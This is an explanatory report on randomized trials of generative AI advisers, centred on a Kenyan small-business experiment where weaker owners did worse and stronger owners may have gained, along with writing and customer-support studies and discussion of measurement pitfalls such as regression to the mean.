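# Why AI advice helps skilled users and misleads struggling ones

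## How the same advice can help one user and harm another

Many people use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT as advisers, to draft a letter, plan a marketing campaign or find the fault in a program. Since early 2023, economists and management researchers have run experiments in which some people get AI and others do the same work without it. The people with AI usually do better on average, but it is much less clear which of them benefit.

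In some trials, the weakest performers gained the most. An AI assistant for customer-support agents raised the output of less skilled agents by roughly a third and did little for the most experienced. In other trials, the pattern was reversed. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser. Owners who had been struggling did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Benzell and Myers (2025) listed ten such studies in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. The gap between workers shrank in seven of them and grew in three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and competitive debating.

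### What the experiments measure

Baseline performance is how well a person did, by the study's own measure, before getting the AI, such as last quarter's profit or the grade on a first essay. Weaker users have a low baseline and stronger users have a high one. Levelling means that access to AI narrows the gap between them, and widening means that it enlarges the gap.

The treatment effect is the difference in outcome caused by access to the AI. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the AI, which usage data alone doesn't provide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. These figures don't show whether the agent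 widened the gap between novices and more skilled users, because everyone in the data used it. The agent could have helped novices a great deal if, for example, they would have succeeded only 1% of the time without it.

Researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people in the sample typically differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one SD moves an average person past about 84% of the group, and a gain of 0.2 SD moves them past about 58%. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of AI that helped both groups on average and helped the lower-scoring group more, although they grouped people by schooling and not by baseline performance. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without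 it, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, which narrowed the gap to 0.139 SD.

Filtering means accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. Overreliance is one way filtering fails, in which a user follows the AI when their own judgement would have been better. According to the publisher's summary of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on the Kenyan trial, this failure was to blame because, when the advice was generic or misleading, weaker performers "lacked the judgment to filter it out".

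### A formula for disagreements

The simple formula below illustrates how the same adviser can help one user and harm another. It was created for this report and does not come from any of the studies.

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. The user forms a view and then sees the AI's. Where the two agree, the advice changes nothing. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the user must either switch or stay put. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, g the share of its right advice that the user accepts, and b the share of its wrong advice that the user accepts. Each piece of right advice accepted turns a wrong answer into a right one, and each piece of wrong advice accepted does the opposite. So:

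gain per disagreement = r·g − (1 − r)·b

Now put two people through an easy task and a hard one, with 100 disagreements each time.

| Task and user | r | g | b | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, weaker user | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 56 | 24 | +32 |
| Easy, stronger user | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32 | 12 | +20 |
| Hard, weaker user | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 | 48 | −16 |
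| Hard, stronger user | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32 | 12 | +20 |

The weaker user accepts 80% of the AI's advice when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. On the easy task, this user still has a net gain of 0.32 per disagreement with the AI, compared with 0.20 for the stronger user, so the gap between them narrows. (Strictly, each figure should be multiplied by how often that person disagrees with the AI. Weaker users will normally disagree with a good adviser more often, which narrows the gap further.) On the hard task, the weaker user loses 0.16 per disagreement while the stronger user still gains 0.20, so the gap widens. Both users behave the same way on both tasks, and the results differ only because the AI is right less often when it contradicts the weaker user on the hard task.

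Let r be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. It differs between two people with the same AI on the same easy task because it depends on the user as well as the AI. Someone who makes many mistakes is usually the one who is wrong in a disagreement. On yes-or-no questions, r is above one half exactly when the AI is right more often than the user overall. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad follows both at the same rate (g = b), so the formula gives a gain when the AI is more accurate than the user and a loss when it is less accurate. The stronger user in the table is more accurate than the AI but still gains from it by taking most of its good advice and refusing most of the bad.

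Weaker users have more errors for the advice to correct, but they may also be worse at telling which advice to take, since checking an answer often draws on the same knowledge as producing one. They are not necessarily worse at this, because many people can recognise a good cover letter without being able to write one, and knowing how far to trust oneself, which researchers call calibration, is separate from skill.

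Poor filtering can be a rational choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. In the paper's numerical example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI alone 65%, so handing the task over improves the work only if the worker catches more than about 38% of the AI's errors. A worker who catches fewer may still hand it over, because doing so saves effort and the employer bears part of the loss from failure. Huang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small difference in checking ability can lead one worker to use the AI carefully and another to use it without checking. The model shows that this pattern can arise among sensible people, but not that it has arisen in any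 particular firm.

The formula leaves out a lot. Advice to cut prices is not simply right or wrong, and one bad suggestion can cost more than ten good ones earn. Having an AI available may also change how hard people think before forming a view.

### Why the weak seem to improve in any case

Any single score reflects both skill and luck. People with an extreme score have usually had extreme luck, which seldom repeats, so their next score tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton first described it more than a century ago, when he found that, on average, tall parents have children shorter than themselves and short parents have children taller than themselves.

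In a hypothetical group of 200 equally skilled salespeople, each sells 60 units in an average month. One month, half are lucky and sell 70 each, and half are unlucky and sell 50. A researcher labels the unlucky half "weak" and the lucky half "strong". The next month's luck is unrelated to the first's, so both halves average 60. The weak group's average has risen by 10 and the strong group's has fallen by 10, though nobody used AI.

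Suppose instead that everyone gets an AI assistant in the second month and that it adds 5 units to each person's sales. The weak half goes from 50 to 65 and the strong half from 70 to 65. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the assistant closed the gap by raising the weak half's sales by 15 and lowering the strong half's by 5. Avoiding this error requires a comparison group without the assistant, split by first-month sales in the same way. In that group, the weak half rises by 10 and the strong half falls by 10. Subtracting those changes gives a treatment effect of 5 for both halves.

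Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that in studies without a control group, people are likely to mistake such changes for a real effect of treatment. In a before-and-after study of AI users, regression toward the mean inflates the gains of weaker users and deflates those of stronger ones. This can easily make AI appear to narrow the gap between them, but it cannot make weaker users appear to decline.

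### Percentages and absolute gaps

A sound experiment can show AI either narrowing or widening the gap between workers, depending on how the gap is measured. Suppose a weaker clerk goes from 10 letters a day to 15 with AI, and a stronger clerk from 20 to 28. The weaker clerk has gained 50% and the stronger one 40%, so the gap has narrowed in relative terms, even though it has grown from 10 letters to 13 in absolute terms. Most experiments, according to Benzell and Myers, measure the absolute difference in output between initially high and initially low performers. Other common measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, divide by the overall level. Both approaches are valid, but a reader has to know which one a study uses before comparing a result in percentages with a result in standard deviations, which are an absolute measure.

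Benzell and Myers also argue that AI can widen the gap between strong and weak workers without any failure of filtering. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and workers hand a task to the AI only when the AI does it better than they do. As a simple example, suppose output is the square root of the product of a worker's two skills. A strong worker with skills of 9 and 4 produces 6, and a weak worker with skills of 1 and 1 produces 1, a gap of 5. If an AI does the first task at level 9, the weak worker's output rises to 3 and the strong worker's stays at 6, so the gap falls to 3. If a later AI does the first task at level 36, both workers use it. The weak worker then produces 6 and the strong worker 12, so the gap is 6, wider than it was without AI.

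The reversal comes from the second task, which the AI cannot do and the strong worker does better than the weak one. The ratio between the two workers falls from six to two and then stays there, so the gap later widens only in absolute terms. Because of this reversal, an experiment with this year's AI may be a poor guide even to whether next year's will widen or narrow the gap. The model also has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge. In it, workers who judge the AI correctly are never worse off for having it, but workers in some trials clearly were.

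### How levelling became the usual expectation

The idea that AI helps the weakest users most owes much to an early experiment by Noy and Zhang, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In January and February 2023, they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it on the second. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

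Access to ChatGPT cut the average time people took by 40% and raised quality by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations. People who got a low grade on the first task improved by one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those who got a high grade kept it and finished about ten minutes sooner.

The design also accounts for regression to the mean. In the group without ChatGPT, the correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41, where 0 means the first grade didn't predict the second and 1 means it predicted it perfectly. People's relative positions therefore changed considerably even without AI. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. The large difference between the two correlations reflects ChatGPT's levelling effect.

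People's results converged largely because they were submitting the same machine's work, which gives less support to the idea of AI as a coach. Almost everyone handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and ChatGPT users got no better grades than its raw output did. Submitting ChatGPT's text was a sound strategy for these tasks, which, as Noy and Zhang point out, required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. In terms of the formula, r was high and there was little bad advice to filter.

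Later reviews also find levelling, but not in every case. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running survey of the evidence up to March 2026, describes levelling as prevalent so far, with notable exceptions. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, sorted experiments by whether the task was simple or complex. A complex task met at least three of four conditions: specialised knowledge, unclear goals, interdependent parts, and a need for much background information. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so levelling is the most common result partly because researchers chose tasks that were convenient to test.

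Creative work shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), puts the average benefit of AI support at 0.27 standard deviations. It attributes the benefit to laypeople and reports none for experts in the field, though the estimates for experts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts the experimental finding that AI narrows these gaps as robust but objects to a wider conclusion that people draw from it. Everyone in the experiments does the same task, whereas in the economy junior and senior staff do different work, and a firm may give the junior's task to the AI alone.

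Complexity is probably not the deciding factor, though. In one of the trials that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues class as simple, Korean undergraduates solved mathematics problems with ChatGPT. Scores fell, and the weakest students lost most, because they could not spot the wrong answers. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a different dividing line, the judgement burden, which is the expertise a person needs to separate usable AI output from the rest. It depends on how much the quality of the output varies and on who has to check it. Dang and Nguyen expect weak users to gain most when the output is reliably good or someone competent has already screened it, and strong users to gain most when users must screen uneven advice themselves. The idea fits both the mathematics students and the professional writers, but Dang and Nguyen drew it partly from trials whose results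 they already knew, so its agreement with those trials is weak evidence for it. It relies most heavily on the case of the Kenyan business owners, who received open-ended advice and had to decide alone what to act on.

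## Small-business owners in Kenya

The Kenyan trial took place between May and November 2023, during ChatGPT's first year. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited owners through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI, partly to avoid a sample of AI enthusiasts, according to the online appendix to *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Three rounds of surveys then screened out people who had no business or failed simple attention checks, leaving 640 owners. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Food, clothing and farming were the most common trades, and the average profit was about 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $120.

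The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to an AI adviser and 318 to a control group, balancing the groups by gender and past business performance. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4, which owners reached through WhatsApp, the country's dominant messaging app. The researchers instructed the model to mentor Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly or high-tech ideas, and answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to get more detail.

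The researchers also gave owners with the adviser a short introduction to it. They warned that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged owners to think carefully about what to act on. Some owners ran into problems despite this general warning. The researchers also urged owners to describe their circumstances, so that a farmer, for instance, would mention the crop, plot size and drought before asking how to earn more.

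The control group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. These made a good placebo because earlier research had found that such guides change almost nothing. Almost nobody mentioned them afterwards.

The researchers surveyed each owner seven times, three before the AI adviser was introduced and four after, and 97% of owners completed every survey. Each survey asked for revenue and profit over the past week and the past month. The researchers put these four figures on a common scale, capped extreme values and averaged them into one performance index. "Weaker" owners scored below the median on this index before the adviser was introduced, and "stronger" owners scored above it. The researchers registered their plan to compare these two groups in August 2023, before the results came in, so they did not choose the split to fit the results.

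### A loss for weaker owners and a less certain gain for stronger ones

Access to the AI adviser had no detectable effect on the average owner's performance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the adviser made weaker owners perform nearly 10% worse and may have made stronger owners perform over 15% better. The treatment effect was more than 0.20 standard deviations lower for the weaker group. The working paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), reports a loss of about 8% for weaker owners and a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between the groups.

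These percentages measure differences from the control group, not changes over time. Average monthly profit in the control group rose from 20,097 shillings in the early surveys to 25,699 in the later ones, so a weaker owner with the adviser could have earned more than before but less than they would have without it. Comparing against the control group also accounts for regression to the mean.

The evidence that AI advice hurt weaker owners is better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Running several tests raises the chance of getting a low p-value by luck, so Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The corrected p-values are 0.02 for the weaker owners' loss, 0.02 for the difference between the groups and 0.09 for the stronger owners' gain. By the usual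 threshold of 0.05, the trial shows harm to weaker owners and only suggests a benefit to stronger ones.

The gain is larger than the loss but estimated less precisely. In the working paper, the loss is 0.09 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.15. The gain is 0.19 SD, but its interval runs from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.38, which is more than three times as wide. Stronger owners' takings vary much more, and a few very good months can change their average a lot. When the researchers capped extreme values more tightly, the estimated gain fell to 0.10 SD, so a good part of it seems to come from the highest values. Otis and colleagues argue that a handful of outliers doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because with the adviser the whole distribution of results shifted down for weaker owners and up for stronger ones.

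The results also depend a little on the choice of scale. The researchers had registered four versions of the index, two in plain shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, which captures proportional changes. The logarithmic versions gave the weakest results, and the researchers set them aside because such scales are unreliable when some values are zero, as they are for a business that has closed. That is a good reason, but it means the headline result comes from the shilling versions, which were more favourable.

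As a further check, the researchers used machine learning to sort owners by how much the adviser was likely to help them, given everything known about them beforehand, instead of splitting them at the median. The half expected to benefit less lost 0.27 SD on average, and the other half gained 0.35 SD. The share of stronger owners was 34 percentage points higher in the half that gained. Both effects are larger than those from the median split, which suggests that past performance is only one of the traits that matter.

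The researchers had also planned to examine gender and previous use of ChatGPT, but neither made a detectable difference. Without the second result, unfamiliarity with chatbots would be an obvious explanation for the weaker owners' losses. In the appendix, 36% of owners reported using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but the researchers wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that 80% had never used any generative AI. These figures are incompatible, and the appendix is the better source because its figure comes from the table of baseline characteristics.

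Stronger owners in the trial are also unlikely to have simply taken customers from weaker ones. The 640 businesses were spread across a country of more than 50 million people, so few could have been competing with one another.

### What the owners asked and what they did

The researchers had planned to explain any effect using seven sets of survey questions, on topics such as management practices, time management and the quality of advice owners could get. None showed a consistent effect, possibly because the adviser dealt with whatever each owner raised. If one owner in ten asks about bookkeeping, better bookkeeping among those owners will barely change the average.

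So the researchers analyzed 4,810 messages from owners, the adviser's replies, and descriptions from both groups of what they had changed in their businesses. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns and did not test a prediction made in advance.

They began with the possibility that weaker owners used the adviser less, or asked it worse questions. The figures in the appendix give little support to either idea:

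| | Weaker owners | Stronger owners |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the adviser something | 90% | 86% |
| Messages sent, average (median) | 18.7 (9) | 15.5 (8) |
| Words per question, average | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received, average (median) | 22.3 (15) | 26.7 (15) |
| Words per answer, average | 168 | 166 |

The two groups also asked about similar topics. About 19% of each group's questions concerned new business ideas, and farming, finance and planning were the next most common. A coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay. Another owner asked what to do about hotel items that kept going missing.

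Broad topics can hide finer differences, so Otis and colleagues also trained a statistical classifier to predict from an owner's questions whether that owner was weaker or stronger. They first converted each owner's questions into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They trained the classifier on most of the owners and tested it on the rest. It was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. Using the adviser's answers instead of the questions did no better, at 48.2%.

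This is decent evidence against a large difference in the questions, but it can't exclude a modest one. The confidence interval for the first result runs from 42% to 58%, and a few hundred owners is a small sample for learning a pattern in 3,072 numbers. Comparing texts also can't show how well a suggestion suits each owner, since two owners may receive identical suggestions that suit only one of them.

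Both weaker and stronger owners acted on the AI's advice, and the stronger owners' changes reflected it slightly more. The researchers checked whether words in the adviser's replies turned up later in the owner's own account of changes to the business, allowing for the words the owner had used in the questions. A word's appearance in the advice raised its chance of appearing in the account by 2.6 percentage points for weaker owners and 3.4 points for stronger ones. This counts against the simplest explanation based on overreliance, in which weaker users follow more of the AI's advice.

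That left the owners' choice of which suggestions to act on. For weaker and stronger owners separately, the researchers computed the average difference between the embeddings of accounts from owners with the adviser and those from owners without it. They then read the pairs of accounts that best matched each average difference. Among weaker owners, the accounts of those with the adviser were full of discounts, special offers and advertising. Among stronger owners, the changes were more specific, and some owners credited the AI. One found another source of power for blackouts. A cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner added a place for soft drinks and tried a new detergent.

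Finally, the researchers counted the words owners used. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounting or advertising, and those with it were 11.8 percentage points more likely to do so. Stronger owners with the adviser were about 10 points more likely to mention the AI than stronger owners without it. For weaker owners, the difference was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Stronger owners with the adviser also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent", "arcade" and "peanut", which the researchers treat as a sign of changes specific to the business.

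### A pool of mixed suggestions

Otis and colleagues explain the result by picturing all the suggestions an owner receives ranked by their effect on the business, from cutting performance by 15% to raising it by 15%. Lowering prices is towards the harmful end, and renting out gaming accessories is towards the helpful end. Earlier experiments mostly gave people narrow tasks on which the AI's help was nearly all good or nearly all bad, so it mattered little which suggestions they picked. Business owners get a mix of good and bad suggestions, so their choices matter more.

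The picture is an illustration, and nobody measured the effect of each suggestion, but an invented example shows what it implies. Suppose the adviser makes the same five suggestions to two owners. The first has healthy margins and room to expand, while the second has thin margins and many competitors. Each owner acts on two of the suggestions, and the total effect on profit is the sum of the two effects.

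| Suggestion | Owner with healthy margins | Owner with thin margins |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | −8% | −12% |
| Pay for advertising | −6% | −8% |
| Start a loyalty card | 0% | −2% |
| Deliver to regular customers | +4% | +2% |
| Rent out new equipment | +10% | +5% |
| **Best two** | **+14%** | **+7%** |
| **Two at random, on average** | **0%** | **−6%** |
| **Worst two** | **−14%** | **−20%** |

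An owner who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones picks at random. With healthy margins, that owner breaks even on average and would have to pick worse than at random to lose money. An owner with thin margins loses 6% by picking at random, because the average suggestion is bad for that business.

The same point holds for any pool. Let k be the number of suggestions an owner acts on, m the average effect of the suggestions in that owner's pool, and s the amount by which the owner's picks beat that average. Then:

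effect on profit = k × (m + s)

Random choice means that s is zero. If the pool is harmless or better on average (m is zero or more), the owner can lose only if s is negative, which means choosing worse than at random. Otherwise, m must be negative. An owner with a bad pool may even have some skill at choosing and still lose, if that skill is too small to make up for the pool. (In terms of the earlier formula for disagreements, this is the user who follows an adviser that is usually wrong when the two disagree.)

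An inability to judge advice therefore explains the Kenyan losses only if something else is also true, and there are two possibilities.

Weaker owners may systematically prefer bad suggestions. A price cut, for example, is familiar, free to start and easy to understand, but for the same reasons the shop next door may already have tried it. If the easy suggestions are also the poor ones, an owner who always picks the easiest will do worse than one who picks at random.

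The pool of AI suggestions may instead have been bad for weaker owners to begin with. The caption to the picture in the working paper describes a case in which most of the AI's suggestions do harm, while the appendix to the published version describes only a pool of mixed quality. Better judgement would be enough to remove the harm if owners choose badly from a decent pool, but if the pool is bad for them, the adviser needs to improve. A stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023 might help, although no model can take account of facts about the business that the owner leaves out.

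The adviser's suggestions could be poor. In one published conversation, a milk seller wrote that they had raised their prices after their supplier did, and that customers were leaving. Over the next two replies, the adviser's suggestions included discounts for bulk purchases, small free gifts and an occasional "buy one get one free" offer. Because the seller's costs had just gone up, giving away every second litre would probably mean selling at a loss.

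### Was poor judgement to blame?

The researchers explain their results more firmly in later articles for a general audience than in their working paper. In MIT Sloan Management Review, they call an owner's judgement the key factor behind the rise or fall in profits. In an article from Columbia Business School, where he now teaches, co-author David Holtz says that users need expertise to complement AI access. In the working paper, the researchers say they do not know whether weaker owners could learn to choose better, or whether the losses come from deeper differences in skill or capability.

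The caution is right, because the trial did not measure judgement. That would have required something like a test in which owners rate suggestions whose value experts have already established. Instead, the researchers inferred poor judgement from what owners did, after finding no differences in the questions they asked or the advice they received. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but the remaining evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the headline result.

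The main evidence about what weaker owners did is a keyword-based count of discounts and advertising. The researchers chose the keywords after reading accounts from the same owners, so the count is not an independent test of what the researchers had noticed. The increase of 11.8 points has a confidence interval from about 1 to 23. The keywords are also crude, and include "free", "offer" and any word that begins with "reduc". The researchers included "free" to catch free delivery, but because of "offer", a shopkeeper who wrote about "offering after sales service" would count as a discounter too.

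A bigger difficulty is that, in the published appendix, stronger owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising more often than weaker owners without it (55% compared with 41%). The adviser raised the weaker group's figure to about 53%, making them more like the stronger owners on this measure. Several of the stronger owners whose accounts illustrate tailored changes, including the car-wash and cybercafé owners, had also cut prices or made special offers.

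So discounts and advertising cannot be bad for every business, but they may still have been bad for the weaker ones. Suppose two shops each sell 100 items a month at 100 shillings. One pays 60 shillings for each item and the other pays 90, so they earn 4,000 and 1,000 shillings. Both cut their prices by 5%. The first shop now earns 35 shillings an item and needs to sell 115 items to make as much as before. The second earns 5 shillings an item and has to sell 200. The same advice, carried out equally well, is a small risk for the first owner but very unlikely to raise profits for the second.

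That would still be a failure of judgement in one sense, since an owner with good judgement would do the calculation and leave prices alone. But this explanation depends on the owner's position in the market as well as on any lack of skill. If it is right, even a capable manager who took over the second shop would find fewer of the adviser's suggestions worth acting on. The surveys recorded both revenue and profit, so comparing owners with similar margins could help to separate the two explanations.

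A lack of capital is another possible cause. Many of the stronger owners' changes cost money, such as stocking cellphones and speakers, adding a salon to a cybercafé or expanding a car wash. An owner who earns a few thousand shillings a month may see that new equipment is the best idea on the list but be unable to afford it, and offer a discount instead because that requires no savings. An observer could mistake this owner for someone who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

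Execution can also be a problem. The milk seller later asked what else to sell, chose dairy products from the adviser's list and tried yoghurt. The adviser had recommended asking customers first, starting with a small quantity and making sure of storage. The seller later reported that no supplier was reliable and that customers did not like the new products. The idea was quite specific to the business, so the trouble looks more like difficulty carrying out a sensible idea than a weakness for generic advice.

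The other published conversation fits the judgement explanation better, because the owner filtered the advice well. The owner, who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus and was in the stronger group, objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers did not have much money. When the adviser recommended collecting customers' opinions, the owner replied that many were passengers passing through, whose views might not reflect everyday trade. The owner eventually tried a special menu and found the returns "quite fair". But the researchers picked these two conversations as illustrations, and two cases can't show how common either pattern was.

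New investment cannot fully explain the weaker owners' worse results. If the costs had appeared within the two months of follow-up and the benefits had come later, profits would have fallen but sales would not. In the working paper, the estimates for weaker owners are negative for both revenues and profits when the researchers analyse them separately. Biased reporting is also an unlikely explanation. The owners reported the figures themselves, but people who want to please researchers would normally exaggerate the benefit of a free tool, not report a loss.

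It is also unclear why the stronger owners tended to credit the AI. They may have worked with it more closely, as the researchers believe, or they may have been more willing to thank an adviser when business was going well.

The finding that the adviser hurt weaker owners is well supported, because it comes from a randomised comparison that the researchers planned in advance. It is plausible that weaker and stronger owners acted on different suggestions, but the evidence for this is exploratory and uses rough measures. The idea that poor judgement caused the difference is a hypothesis. Thin margins, lack of money and trouble with execution are other possible causes, and all of these could easily have worked together.

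### Later trials with small firms

No later trial has repeated the Kenyan one closely enough to confirm or contradict it. The closest is *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), a registered experiment with 332 small-business owners in Kampala, half of whom have access to a customised AI mentor. The researchers will measure sales and profits over several surveys. The mentor was due to be available until November 2026 and the study runs until the end of 2027, so there are no results yet. The trial has about half as many owners as the Kenyan one, which will make it harder to detect a difference between weaker and stronger owners.

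Two other registered trials are less directly relevant. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, plan to study a spoken AI service in Tanzania and measure outcomes such as financial literacy, borrowing and business skills. In Chile, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, plan to test a short online course that teaches owners to use generative AI for marketing, stock and record-keeping. The course might change how well owners use AI advice, but the trial does not test the advice itself.

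Completed trials show that AI can help small firms when it has a different role. *AI for social good*, Marsheck's overview for the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, describes new sellers on a Chinese e-commerce site who received business training materials. An AI tool selected the materials for each seller using up-to-date data on their performance. These sellers earned more than others who were not offered training. The tool did some of the filtering that the Kenyan owners had to do themselves, so the result fits the judgement explanation. But it fits the other explanations equally well, because the tool also had information about each business that the WhatsApp adviser lacked. The comparison also cannot show how much the AI's selection added, because the other sellers got no training.

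Marsheck also reports that profits grew at small and mid-sized Czech firms whose workers were trained to use AI, compared with similar firms. The registration of a Czech trial, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, describes several workshops with supporting materials, which is much more help than a brief introduction to a chatbot.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) offers another contrast. It describes a large online retail platform that built generative AI into parts of its business, including product descriptions and a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions before a sale. Sales rose in several of these uses, and the paper suggests that the technology may be most valuable to participants who face greater obstacles at the outset. Here the AI did a defined job, and no seller had to pick a strategy from a list. The evidence on sellers is limited, however, because the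 trials of the chatbot and the product descriptions covered only products that the platform sold itself, so the researchers could not compare weaker sellers with stronger ones.

The result most like the Kenyan one comes from richer firms. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 high-growth startups, in which researchers showed a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the best results improved much more than the typical ones.

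That result shows outcomes widening, but the 90th percentile refers to how firms ranked after the experiment, and a firm near the top at the end may have started anywhere in the ranking. The Kenyan study grouped owners by their performance before they had the AI adviser, so it could show that the adviser hurt people who were already struggling. The startups also received examples of how to use AI, while the Kenyan owners received advice from an AI. The startup experiment supports the idea that firms differ greatly in how well they can use AI, but it doesn't show whether weaker firms do worse when they try.

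## Customer-support agents at a US software firm

Technical support for business software is a narrower job than running a business, and AI advice helped the weaker support workers most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small US firms. About nine in ten agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. They helped customers by text chat with matters such as payroll, tax and locked accounts. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

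The company introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The assistant followed each chat and showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and agents could send them, edit them or ignore them. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so the size of its effects is a poor guide to what a similar tool would do today.

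### How a staggered rollout reveals an effect

The company assigned the assistant at random only in a small pilot. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session first, and only two people taught these sessions, so agents started using the assistant over several months. In an average team, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

Agents who were still waiting provide the comparison group. Suppose one agent gets the assistant in November and a colleague has to wait until January. Between October and November, the first agent goes from 2.0 resolved issues per hour to 2.5, and the colleague goes from 1.8 to 2.0. The colleague's rise of 0.2 is an estimate of how much the first agent would have improved anyway, perhaps because November's questions were easier. The estimated effect of the assistant is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 issues per hour.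 Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to all agents and months at once, using an equation that amounts to:

issues per hour = agent's usual level + month's general level + effect of time in the job + β × (1 with the assistant, 0 without) + chance

Here β is the treatment effect. The equation has to include the agent's usual level because the agents who eventually got the assistant were already better. They resolved 2.0 issues per hour before getting it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it.

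The equation removes lasting differences between agents, but not differences in how fast they were improving. Managers decided whom to train and when. If they picked agents who were about to improve anyway, β would wrongly include that improvement. Random assignment would have spread such agents evenly, on average, between those with the assistant and those without.

There are some reasons to think this did not happen on a large scale. Managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service, which has little to do with who was improving. Output also jumped in the first month with the assistant and stayed up, whereas ordinary improvement is usually more gradual. As a check, the researchers predicted each agent's start date from when the first person on their team started, which removes managers' choices among teammates from the estimate. With this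 method, the estimated effect rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues per hour. Managers could still have favoured some teams over others.

The pilot would have been a better test, but the researchers did not know which agents were in its control group. They had to compare the 22 pilot agents who got the assistant with everyone who did not yet have it, and they found a gain of 0.20 issues resolved per hour.

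A staggered rollout can also bias a standard regression, which partly compares agents who have just received the assistant with agents who already have it. If the earlier agents are still improving because of the assistant, the regression will understate its effect. Four newer methods avoid these comparisons, and their estimates range from 0.22 to 0.58 issues per hour, or about 11% to 29% of the average before the assistant. The assistant clearly raised output, but the size of the gain is less certain than the headline figure of 15% suggests.

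### Large gains at the bottom and none at the top

That 15% is the 0.30 issues per hour from the main equation divided by the earlier average of 1.97. This estimate covers only about 2,200 of the agents, because the company's subcontractors did not consistently record whether issues were resolved. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved hardly changed on average.

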